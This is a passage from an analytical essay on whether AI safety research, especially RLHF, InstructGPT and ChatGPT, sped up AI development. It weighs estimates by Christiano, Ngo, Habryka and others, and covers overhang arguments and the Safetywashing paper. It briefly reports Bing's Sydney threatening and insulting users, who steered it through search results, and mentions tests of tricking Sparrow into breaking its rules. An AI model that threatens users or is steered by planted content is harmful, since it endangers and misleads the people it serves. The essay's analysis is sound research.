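The reward model's scores then replaced the contractors' judgements. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only imitates human judgement, enough training against it will lead the language model to produce bad answers that score well. The team therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model's answers moved away from those of the supervised version. They could also collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and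 repeat the process.

Safety researchers liked this approach because people can recognise many things they cannot define. For example, most people can tell which of two answers is better, though nobody has a formula for an honest and useful one. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) says he expected the simple version to run into trouble, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of what a very capable system does, and such a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He wanted to move on to scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical even in its simplest form, so he first set out to show that it worked.

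### Better behaved and easier to sell

InstructGPT's training worked very well. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, although both models had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where answers should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

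The alignment training also took little computing. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second. For the largest model, the supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, together less than 2% of the original training. The researchers concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the work OpenAI's customers wanted done. They presented this as a lesson for alignment research, but it could also have served as a commercial argument for the training.

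The same method could make a model both safer and more useful because the contractors judged both qualities. They recorded whether an answer followed the instruction, kept to a requested length, made up facts or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Safety and usefulness conflict when the user intends harm. During training the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, and the resulting models usually complied with harmful requests. When told to produce toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did. It was no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

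It is less obvious that the method made the models more capable. Scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French translation, fell after RLHF. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing some of the original training text back in. RLHF made a model with 1.3 billion parameters much better at applying its knowledge to what people asked, but did not give it more knowledge than a model a hundred times its size. So if alignment research sped up AI here, it was mainly by making existing ability easy to use, which brought in customers and then investors.

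### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

Ngo's *What just happened?* (August 2026) is the fullest account of how this research became a product. Ngo saw part of this happen after joining DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and he relies on colleagues and two recent books for much of the rest.

Ngo thinks the theory and the engineering separated early. Around 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for scalable oversight. Christiano proposed building a capable system out of many copies of a model that imitated people, because he thought imitation was fairly safe. Irving proposed having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. But the three researchers and Dario Amodei actually built RLHF, first for simple simulated tasks and then for language models. Ngo finds it telling that the papers added reinforcement learning to imitation to improve performance, when Christiano's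 safety argument had rested on imitation. He sees very little difference between this work and what a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done.

That comparison shows less about motives than Ngo sometimes suggests, because two people with opposite aims can reasonably take the same first step. But it does show that outsiders could not judge the likely effect of such work from the label "alignment research".

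WebGPT is a clearer example. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning, led this project to let GPT-3 search the web before it answered. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. In its paper on the system, OpenAI reported results that measure the quality of the product as much as its honesty. People preferred WebGPT's answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

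According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", meaning that the team kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. This is one unnamed person's recollection, though it fits what OpenAI published. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, faster than any consumer application before it.

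### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind turned to chatbots later, and by Ngo's account a safety researcher, Irving, led it to them. Its senior scientists expected general intelligence to come from agents learning in game-like worlds, and paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, describes him warning his new colleagues that they needed to improve. He knew, but could not tell them, that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He also argued, against DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, that a system could learn most of what it needed from language alone.

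In 2020 Irving and his colleague Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title presents the work as a way to improve the alignment of dialogue agents, and the researchers did test how often users could trick the model into breaking rules about harmful behaviour. But Ngo also considers Sparrow important to the later development of Gemini, Google's main commercial model. Hassabis has said that he expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Because he ran a competing company and had been sceptical of the approach, he is a better witness to its commercial value than its inventors or their critics.

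Irving brought DeepMind both a method and the knowledge that a rival was ahead. Any senior researcher changing jobs could have brought that knowledge, so this part of the story is more about people than research. Ngo more harshly questions the reasons people gave for speeding up language models. He recalls colleagues arguing that it would help because language models were a safer route to general AI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning. Yet safety researchers at all three companies first enlarged their language models and then applied reinforcement learning to them, which Ngo takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. It could also be a reasonable compromise, since a model that learned mostly from human text and then received a little reinforcement learning is quite different from one that learned everything by trial and error. Still, anyone who feared reinforcement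 learning should have explained why a little was safe.

*A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, Anthropic's first paper, aimed for a model that was helpful, honest and harmless, and argued that large language models were now good enough that it was "time to tackle alignment directly." Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that no such assistant existed to be aligned. Anthropic had to invent one in order to have something to train, and that assistant was the forerunner of Claude, the product it sells. A second paper, on training a helpful and harmless assistant, applied RLHF at scale. It reported that the training improved larger models' results on almost all standard language tests, whereas OpenAI had worked to reduce the loss in performance that such training caused.

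Ngo credits Anthropic with holding Claude back until after ChatGPT came out. But he thinks RLHF did not lead where its inventors promised. They meant it as a step towards principled ways for people to check what AI systems do, and "to a first approximation" the next step never came. Anthropic instead handed more of the checking to AI systems, beginning with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, replacing many of the human comparisons. This too can be defended as alignment research, and it also removes a costly bottleneck in making chatbots.

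### Two books and a withdrawn claim

The two journalists who have investigated this history most closely both concluded that safety arguments at the AI companies had backfired. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* concentrates on OpenAI, and quotes Amodei explaining that since nobody knew what AGI would look like, his team looked for systems that posed at least some of its difficulties. Hao points out that this reasoning assumes AGI was coming anyway. She thinks it was not, and that OpenAI's giant models and the race that followed were "the opposite of inevitable." Mallaby puts more weight than Hao on the safety researchers' enthusiasm for scale, and less on OpenAI's peculiarities. He says the aggressive scaling that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured started a destabilising race.

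Ngo considers both accounts partly wrong. He says Hao underrates how steadily computing was getting cheaper, which would have let somebody else build such models. Mallaby was referring to the enlargement of GPT-2, which Christiano told Ngo he had not supported. Irving had supported it, and told Mallaby that the team struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger." This disagreement matters because critics often conflate RLHF with the decision by people worried about safety to train much larger models. Christiano thinks the safety researchers' part in training language models is the more serious argument against them, and the more interesting one to discuss.

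Citing new evidence, Ngo has also withdrawn his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the 2020 scaling-laws paper. He had made the claim while contrasting Amodei with outsiders who kept quiet about ideas that might speed up AI. Ngo still believes the paper did much to alert academic researchers to the prospect of AGI, but his retraction weakens any argument, including Ellen's, that treats its publication as proof of Amodei's recklessness.

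By comparison, some of the outsiders whom Ngo praised withheld work that could have made AI more capable. A researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, more than a year before it became common, and did not publicise it. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default for similar reasons. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit, who works with a Prague group studying alignment, recalled that in early 2023 the group discussed giving models a place to write down their thoughts and decided not to pursue it. He said the group got no credit for this and had trouble with funding and keeping people. So researchers could see the danger of making AI more capable and act on it, but the ecosystem gave them little incentive to.

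### Would imitation have been enough?

Christiano defends his own work partly by arguing that RLHF was not very important commercially. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says that imitation works nearly as well, that companies could have fixed many obvious problems with cruder methods, and that these problems mattered less than the quality of the underlying model. He also thinks that researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail. Without RLHF, warnings about its limits would have been about a method nobody had tried.

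Habryka replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he was "very confused" to read this just after the success of ChatGPT, since he saw RLHF as roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano disagreed. He said OpenAI had also improved the underlying model considerably, designed ChatGPT for conversation, and made it easy for anyone to try. He thought the public had not noticed how good the models had become, and that a version trained by imitating good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

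Ngo's rebuttal to that last claim contains an error. He quotes OpenAI's finding that people preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and adds in brackets that this GPT-3 had itself gone through supervised fine-tuning. If so, a small model trained with RLHF would have done better than a much larger one trained by imitation, and Christiano would be clearly wrong. But in the chart Ngo cites, the supervised model with 175 billion parameters is only the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often contractors preferred each model's answers to the baseline's. The small model was preferred to GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Since InstructGPT had gone through both imitation and RLHF, this result can't show which of them mattered.

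The same paper contains a figure that better supports Ngo's argument. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the supervised baseline about 73% of the time. That is a preference of nearly three to one for RLHF over imitation alone, a wider gap than "nearly as well" suggests. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has cautioned that InstructGPT probably overfitted to the people who rated it. The researchers checked for this with contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But the new contractors came from the same agencies, and preferring an answer in a paid comparison is not the same as paying for a product.

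Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* proposed another comparison, between two models that OpenAI sold in 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and the model outputs that reviewers rated highest, and had trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen tests suggesting a real but modest difference. One commenter, who had tried to hold conversations with the older model, found ChatGPT obviously better on the day it was released. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. The older model also learned from human ratings, so if it was nearly as good, that would show that reinforcement learning was unnecessary, but not that human feedback was.

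In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted users. Habryka argued that Microsoft had probably trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result could not have succeeded commercially. Ngo repeats the example as though it were established that Sydney was trained this way, but that claim rests on a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in reading live search results, which users exploited to steer it. The episode fits the view that RLHF mattered, but the contractors' 73% figure is firmer evidence.

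The evidence favours Habryka and Ngo on the narrow point. RLHF made chatbots noticeably better at what customers wanted, and the head of a rival company thought it essential. But Christiano is right that it was one of several causes, and nobody has measured its contribution separately from those of a stronger model and a free, simple website.

### Days, weeks or months

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, then tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. Habryka began with a guess that it had brought an additional $10 billion of investment into AI. Christiano thought this absurdly high until he learned how broadly Habryka was counting. Habryka put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at Google and Microsoft, which made his $10 billion between 2% and 5% of the total, a share Christiano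 could accept.

They still drew different conclusions from it. In the exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI and thought there was some chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks through ChatGPT alone.

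Christiano put his own contribution much lower. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He said this might put him among the hundred people who had done the most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten.

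These numbers are all estimates. A commenter thought the investment figures were inflated, because four large companies could not each spend $50 billion in a year without hiring tens of thousands of people almost at once. If he was right, an extra $10 billion would have been a larger share of total investment. The estimates also date from early 2023, before anyone knew how large the boom would become. Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Christiano suggested asking how much earlier ChatGPT caused money to be spent that somebody would have spent eventually, and his low figures depend on the answer being "not much". He also made an overhang argument, that holding RLHF back would have made later progress faster.

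Even so, a committed critic writing soon after ChatGPT's success estimated a speed-up of only months. A speed-up of that size could be worth accepting if RLHF had brought a real solution to alignment closer. Christiano admits he was wrong to expect debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small models. They needed models roughly a hundred times larger. He says researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited small models. He finds this the most compelling argument against his research. It is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives and it makes the early start much less valuable for alignment.

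### Tests that could not separate safety from capability

If an alignment method also makes models more useful, researchers need a way to tell improvements in alignment from improvements in usefulness. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by a group led from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, examined whether the field's standard safety tests could do this. The group used dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the group could reduce each model's scores to a single number for general capability, by finding the one dimension along which the models differed most. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety test correlated with that number.

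Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. More capable models did better on tests of truthfulness and on ratings of how well they conversed, whether or not anyone had worked to make them safer. Tests of social bias, and of whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, had much weaker links to capability. "Safetywashing" takes its title from the danger that a company could train a bigger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety. It recommends that safety researchers concentrate on measures that do not improve with scale alone.

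*Safetywashing* does not overturn OpenAI's results. Ouyang and colleagues had used TruthfulQA, one of the tests on which scores rose with capability, as evidence of alignment, but they compared models of the same size built on the same GPT-3, so scale could not explain the gain. Nor does a correlation across models show that safety research caused capabilities to rise. *Safetywashing* showed only that for years the field had judged its progress partly with tests that could not detect whether alignment was catching up with capability. A researcher could sincerely report success on such a test even if the gap between the two had not changed. The models examined in the paper are now several generations old, and the correlations may have changed since.

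A different objection applies even to alignment work that succeeds. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, one commenter argued that companies will always fix faults that embarrass them or lose them customers, and that fixing these faults early gives no extra time for safety because the companies move on sooner to the next, more dangerous system. The commenter would rather have had researchers spend those years on problems that no customer would notice. Another replied that a company wanting to fix a problem is a much weaker condition than the world being willing to stop until somebody does, so early work can still help with problems that are visible but not obvious enough to force a pause. That seems right, but anyone who proposes commercially useful safety work still has the burden of proof. A third commenter said that a company that cannot make a model behave cannot sell it, and so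 cannot pay for the next one.

### Automating alignment research

The same dispute has returned over using AI systems to do alignment research. Supporters hope that models will soon be able to propose ideas, run experiments and check one another's work faster than people can, and that safety could then keep pace with capability. Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI and later went to Anthropic, has advocated this approach for years. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Anthropic has pushed hard towards it over the past year. He expects the approach to speed up the development of AI by AI much more than its supporters think, because a model that is better at alignment research will also be better at capabilities research.

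There are good reasons to agree with him about the skills. Experiments on current models consist largely of writing code, preparing data, training a model, reading the results and deciding what to try next, whether the aim is to align the model or make it stronger. A system that can carry out one kind of experiment can carry out the other with a different instruction. Ngo thinks that if companies had been automating alignment research a few years ago, that work could easily have produced reasoning models, which think at length before answering and drove much of the progress of 2025.

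Capabilities and alignment research differ most in how easily their results can be checked. A cheaper way to train models can be judged by how much it lowers the cost. Some alignment work can also be scored, for example by how often a weaker model correctly supervises a stronger one, and an automated researcher can try hundreds of variations to improve the score. But much of what alignment researchers most need to know can't be scored this way, because they worry that a system might look safe by every available measure and still be dangerous. Automation is therefore likely to help first with the alignment work that most resembles ordinary engineering, and it will help ordinary engineering at least as much. A commenter noted that Anthropic's written plan was for automated researchers to help with fairly simple alignment tasks, which are the ones that overlap most with ordinary engineering.

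To be useful on questions without a score, models would have to get better at judgement and abstract argument, and companies would pay a great deal for that. Ngo suspects that scalable oversight, the research RLHF was meant to prepare for, may be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He thinks methods for grading work that is hard to check would supply valuable training data for today's models but still be too weak to supervise much more capable ones. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and disputes much of Ngo's case, agrees that progress on alignment will almost inevitably speed up commercialisation.

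The research groups outside the companies face the same choice. Another commenter on Ngo's post said Redwood Research had begun putting more effort into making models better at conceptual work, and had explained its reasons much less fully than it did for AI control. The commenter feared that junior researchers would copy this work without understanding the reasons for it, and that this would risk more harm than copying the control research had. An outside group can at least publish its reasons for expecting its work to help alignment more than capability, and say in advance what result would change its mind. Christiano wrote at length to justify RLHF in 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

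## Would the same AI have arrived anyway?

Christiano's main defence of RLHF was that somebody else would soon have developed it. Moskovitz says much the same about the money for OpenAI. If they are right, the ecosystem affected when some of the technology arrived, but not the technology itself. Few people doubt that large language models would have come eventually, but there is disagreement about how long that would have taken.

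### What other companies were doing

Google and Microsoft were training language models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-3 came out. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Within a year Google had trained a model with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion, and neither did so out of worry about extinction. This counts against a claim the blogger henryaj makes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, that it is not obvious anyone else was spending millions on training language models or wanted to, though he admits that "the counterfactual is unknown." But GPT-3 was ten times larger than Microsoft's model, and he may be right that the scaling laws made training a model that large look like a safe bet.

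Rivals then matched GPT-3 fairly quickly. Rethink Priorities, a research group with its own roots in effective altruism, studied nine such models in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. It found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published in May 2020. Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3 with a model that it released openly. In February 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues) listed GPT-3, Gopher and a joint model from Microsoft and Nvidia among "many others" of the type.

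These dates mostly measure how long copying takes, so they support the defence less than they seem to. Rethink Priorities found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the later models. Most developers lacked computing power, but DeepMind and Google apparently lacked only the insight that such models were useful and improved predictably with size. A company in that position can catch up within months of a public demonstration, but might have waited much longer without one. Irving, a safety researcher, helped start Gopher, so it is also a poor guide to what an industry with no interest in safety would have done.

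The study's guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between one and 18 months. Adding this to Gopher's seven months suggests that, without GPT-3, a model of that quality would have appeared roughly 13 months later than it did, with a range of 8 to 25 months.

The best evidence that ChatGPT itself was replaceable comes from Google. In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but kept it from the public. Two of the researchers behind it left and opened their own chatbot service, Character.AI, about ten weeks before ChatGPT came out. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google took only about ten weeks to announce a public chatbot based on LaMDA. So a company outside the ecosystem already had a similar product and could release it quickly, but it chose not to for a year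 and a half, until a competitor forced it to act. Without ChatGPT, somebody would probably have launched a popular chatbot in 2023 or 2024, but it is much less certain that it would have started the same rush.

Falling hardware costs would eventually have let many more organisations afford to train GPT-3, which is a good answer to Hao's view that only OpenAI could have produced it. But they don't show that it would have come soon. Suppose a training run costs $5 million and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which is close to the long-run trend for graphics chips. A laboratory that can spend only $1.25 million has to wait five years, although Google could easily have paid for GPT-3's training run in 2020.

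### How many months?

Several people have estimated the acceleration, but their estimates measure different things.

| Alleged cause | What came sooner | By how much | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days | Christiano |
| ChatGPT's release | Powerful AI | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| ChatGPT's release | Powerful AI | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |
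| Anthropic's existence | Powerful AI | 3–5 months | A LessWrong critic, 2023 |
| Knowledge of GPT-3 | Language models at DeepMind and Google | 6 months (1–18) | Rethink Priorities |
| Everyone with effective altruist motives | Advanced AI | 6 months to 3 years | An insider on EA's forum, 2023 |
| OpenAI's existence | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years | Ellen |

All of these are guesses, though Rethink Priorities based its guess on case studies. The exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* shows how people arrive at such figures. Christiano thought that 2–5% more investment in AI might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka counted the money ChatGPT attracted as three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment. That alone would give three to ten weeks, and he raised his estimate to eight to sixteen to account for the chance of a transformed race.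 He took the multiplier from an earlier guess that he said he had made more or less at random.

Christiano suggested checking claims like this by adding up the effects of all the events credited with transforming AI investment. If the total is far more than investment ever varied, some of the claims are exaggerated. He later noticed that this check is weaker than it sounds. When events are independent, some push investment up while others push it down, so the squares of their effects add up rather than the effects themselves. A hundred independent events that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical swing of only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². So ChatGPT could have raised investment by $10 billion even if dozens of other events had effects as large.

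Whether earlier products brought powerful AI sooner is even harder to judge. The critic who blamed Anthropic for a speedup of three to five months believed that competition from Anthropic had made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. He expected powerful AI to arrive sooner by an even larger margin, because early products attract money and talent, and the gains compound. A defender of careful AI companies asked him to imagine that OpenAI had held back ChatGPT but released GPT-4 when it actually did. The leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed in the meantime. If investors respond to the best system they can see, the delay would have had little lasting effect, because GPT-4 would have drawn them in a few months later. But if money and people take a fixed time to flow into a field once the excitement starts, each month's delay to ChatGPT would have delayed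 much of what followed. The defender thought the truth was somewhere in between, and added that a later ChatGPT would also have meant later attention from policymakers.

### The overhang argument

Some defenders go further and say that faster early progress made AI safer by reducing overhang, the unused room for rapid progress. AI advances through several inputs, including chips, money, better algorithms and people's understanding of what the systems can do. If developers neglect one input while the others keep growing, easy improvements accumulate. Eventually somebody makes them all at once, and governments and safety researchers have little time to react. Making improvements as they become possible leaves fewer for a sudden jump.

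For example, suppose the largest training run that companies can afford grows fourfold every year. Companies that always train the largest model they can will take three fourfold steps in three years. If they instead wait three years and then train the largest model they can, they will take a single 64-fold step.

Christiano applied the argument to his own work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Without RLHF, he said, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they saw their mistake. He would much rather the training run for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since companies that already spend heavily cannot increase their spending as fast. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he saw less value in extra years before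 then. He claimed that these effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of going slower.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that people can use this argument to justify speeding up anything. In the simplest model of progress, work takes time, so starting earlier gets you further. Overhang reverses this only if something else will limit the pace later, and people tend to assume that the limit will be whatever they are not working on. For example, people improving algorithms expect a shortage of chips, while people encouraging investment expect the easy ideas to run out. Ngo adds that AI safety people have worked on getting US visas for AI researchers, and that some have considered starting a large European AI project. He calls this reasoning a "bottleneck of the gaps", because if safety-minded people find reasons to speed up every input, none is left to slow progress down.

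Ngo also remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would relieve an overhang of computing power. He later heard that Altman planned to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would add to the overhang Altman had said he wanted to reduce.

Chips were the most plausible limit, because factories take years to build. But companies order more chips when AI sells well. Ngo cites a report that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. He adds that Aschenbrenner's fund has put $400 million into breaking a bottleneck in chip production. Since the boom that followed ChatGPT began, companies have bought many chips that they would otherwise have ordered later or not at all. The 64-fold example leaves out this effect, because in it the training run a company can afford grows at the same rate whether or not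 anybody trains a model.

The hardware argument has another problem if AI systems become good at AI research. In a "software-only singularity", they improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without any new chips. Suppose it takes 12 months to double the efficiency of AI software, and each doubling lets the AI systems finish the next in 80% of the time. The next doublings take 9.6 months, then 7.7, and so on. Mathematically, an unlimited number fit into five years, since 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, though physical limits would end the process sooner. If good ideas become harder to find and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, progress slows, and further progress depends on more chips.

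Defenders of early progress expected that if the world had no spare chips, AI could not advance much further until more were made. If better software can sustain the acceleration by itself, there is no such wait, and early progress has only brought the acceleration closer. Ngo does not expect a software-only singularity, but he objects that many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take the possibility seriously, and that the old argument makes no sense if they are right. Defenders could reply that a software explosion would be less dangerous if it began while the world had fewer chips for AI to run on. This is reasonable, but it fails if early progress caused the boom in chips. Marks, who defends much of Christiano's other reasoning, now thinks the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked".

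### When the other builders are also worried about safety

"Someone else would have done it" is a good excuse only if that person would have acted whatever you did. Christiano gave the example of Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, and thought he would have come up with RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was concerned about safety himself and might have stopped if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

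Habryka said he would be more impressed by an RLHF team at a company with no connection to Christiano. He knew of none between GPT-3 and ChatGPT except Anthropic's, which he did not count because many of the same people had moved there. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind's Sparrow does not refute him, because Irving led it. Ngo similarly argues in *What just happened?* that the most likely rivals to the ChatGPT launch were other researchers who said they cared about alignment and who also justified their work by saying someone else would do it.

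An invented case shows how this reasoning fails. Three safety-minded groups could each build a system this year, and a company indifferent to safety would build it two years later. Each group calculates that if it holds back, another will finish three months later, so going ahead speeds things up by only three months. All three calculations are correct, but if all three groups had held back, the system would have arrived two years later. The three estimates add up to only nine months, which leaves fifteen months of the speed-up uncounted.

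So Christiano's few days and the insider's six months to three years could both be right, because the first estimate is for a single researcher and the second is for everyone with similar motives. The second matters more in judging institutions that funded, advised and recruited for several of these groups at once. Ngo's remedy is for people to choose as though they were deciding for many others like them.

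henryaj suggests that AI researchers should have followed the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. But a group in Paris declined and published its results in 1939. Even if everyone worried about AI had held back, they would have delayed the technology only until Google, Microsoft or Meta developed it.

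### Would companies have done the safety work too?

If companies would have built these products without help from the ecosystem, they might also have made them behave properly. Christiano comes close to saying so in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he argues that people who run into problems RLHF can fix will use it later, when it is easier. He uses this to answer the worry that RLHF hides problems, but it also means that much of RLHF's benefit would have come anyway. The remaining benefit of his early start is the time it gave researchers to work on harder problems.

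A commenter on *What just happened?* called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count the good effects of one's work as counterfactual but not the bad ones. By the same standard, critics who say that nobody else would have developed RLHF for years must also credit its inventors with years of better-behaved models. Marks accepts part of the argument, saying that companies can often move researchers who are not mainly motivated by safety onto alignment work that also makes products more valuable.

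This suggests that outsiders should work on problems that companies would neglect. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor known for early work on digital money, divides safety problems into legible and illegible ones. Company leaders and officials can recognise and understand legible problems, such as a chatbot that threatens its users. They would probably overlook illegible ones, such as a system whose ideas about ethics are mistaken in ways nobody knows how to check.

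Raemon, the LessWrong writer who argued under Ngo's post that fixing embarrassing faults early gains no time, relied on this distinction. Suppose a company will notice a problem in year 6 and be able to build dangerous AI in year 10, so it has four years to fix the problem. If safety researchers help the company's products succeed and everything happens a year earlier, the company still has four years, from year 5 to year 9, but the people working on illegible problems have nine years instead of ten. Raemon allows for exceptions, such as early work that changes a company's culture or how governments respond. Without a specific reason like these, he expects commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless."

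A commenter replied that AI development may continue while a company is still working on a problem. If the solution takes five years, a company that starts in year 6 will still lack it in year 10, while researchers who started in year 2 would have had it by year 7. He accepted a milder version of Raemon's argument, that more visible problems will attract more effort without outside help, so outsiders can often do more by making hidden problems visible. He concluded that most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably achieve much more at an independent or government evaluator.

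Marks has a different worry about working on illegible problems. He thinks researchers who rely on argument alone are likely to fall for intellectual fads, whereas practical uses help them find out which of their insights are real. This is a good reason to test ideas on real models, but researchers can often do that without improving a company's product.

### How much acceleration the evidence allows

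Advanced AI would have arrived without the ecosystem. Google and Microsoft were enlarging their language models before GPT-3, and Google had a chatbot that it could release within weeks. But it is hard to believe that the ecosystem's institutions together sped it up by only a few days. Google and DeepMind had not seen the value of such models, and Meta took almost two years to match one that OpenAI had publicly described.

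These events together probably brought language models as good as GPT-3 forward by about one to two years. People at OpenAI with no connection to effective altruism or LessWrong were responsible for part of that, but without Irving, DeepMind would probably have taken longer. The effect on powerful AI is likely to be smaller, because large companies could have made up some of the lost time once they understood what the models could do. A fair range for powerful AI is about two months to three years. The effect would be near the lower end if Christiano is roughly right about how little each event mattered, and near the upper end if early investment compounded and companies outside the ecosystem would have been slow to start. The evidence fits an effect of less than eighteen months better than a longer one, but it is too weak to rule out either end.

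## Do these institutions hold back or misdirect useful technology?

Someone who expects powerful AI to do great good could count a speed-up of two months to three years in the ecosystem's favour. Yet the people most eager for the technology are among the ecosystem's angriest opponents, because they think its campaigners and advisers are persuading governments to block it. Other critics, many of whom study discrimination and labour, don't want AI companies to go faster. They think the ecosystem has helped those companies build the wrong kind of AI and overlook the people AI hurts today.

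### The cost of delay

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in many AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. 404 Media reported that he wrote that impeding AI "is a form of murder" and listed existential risk, trust and safety, and tech ethics among the ideas he considered enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) replied that Bankman-Fried's fraud trial, then under way, was showing what happens when people ignore risk management in pursuit of growth. Bankman-Fried had been one of the ecosystem's largest donors, so this reply does little to help its case.

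Andreessen's accusation has a serious argument behind it. In making the accelerationist case, Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) points out that tens of millions of people have cancer, many millions have Alzheimer's disease, and 700 million live in poverty. If advanced AI could relieve much of this suffering, every month of delay would harm people. If it would prevent ten million deaths a year, a month's delay would mean about 830,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.01 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 1%, and thinks a month of extra care would remove a hundredth of it, should be roughly indifferent to the delay. Accelerationists regard the danger as science fiction, so they see almost no benefit in waiting.

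The argument also assumes that safety rules would delay the cures. A new drug has to go through clinical trials even if AI designed it, and a rule about the largest AI models may not apply to the narrower tools that hospitals use. So whether the charge holds depends on what people in the ecosystem have persuaded governments to do.

### Fellows in Washington

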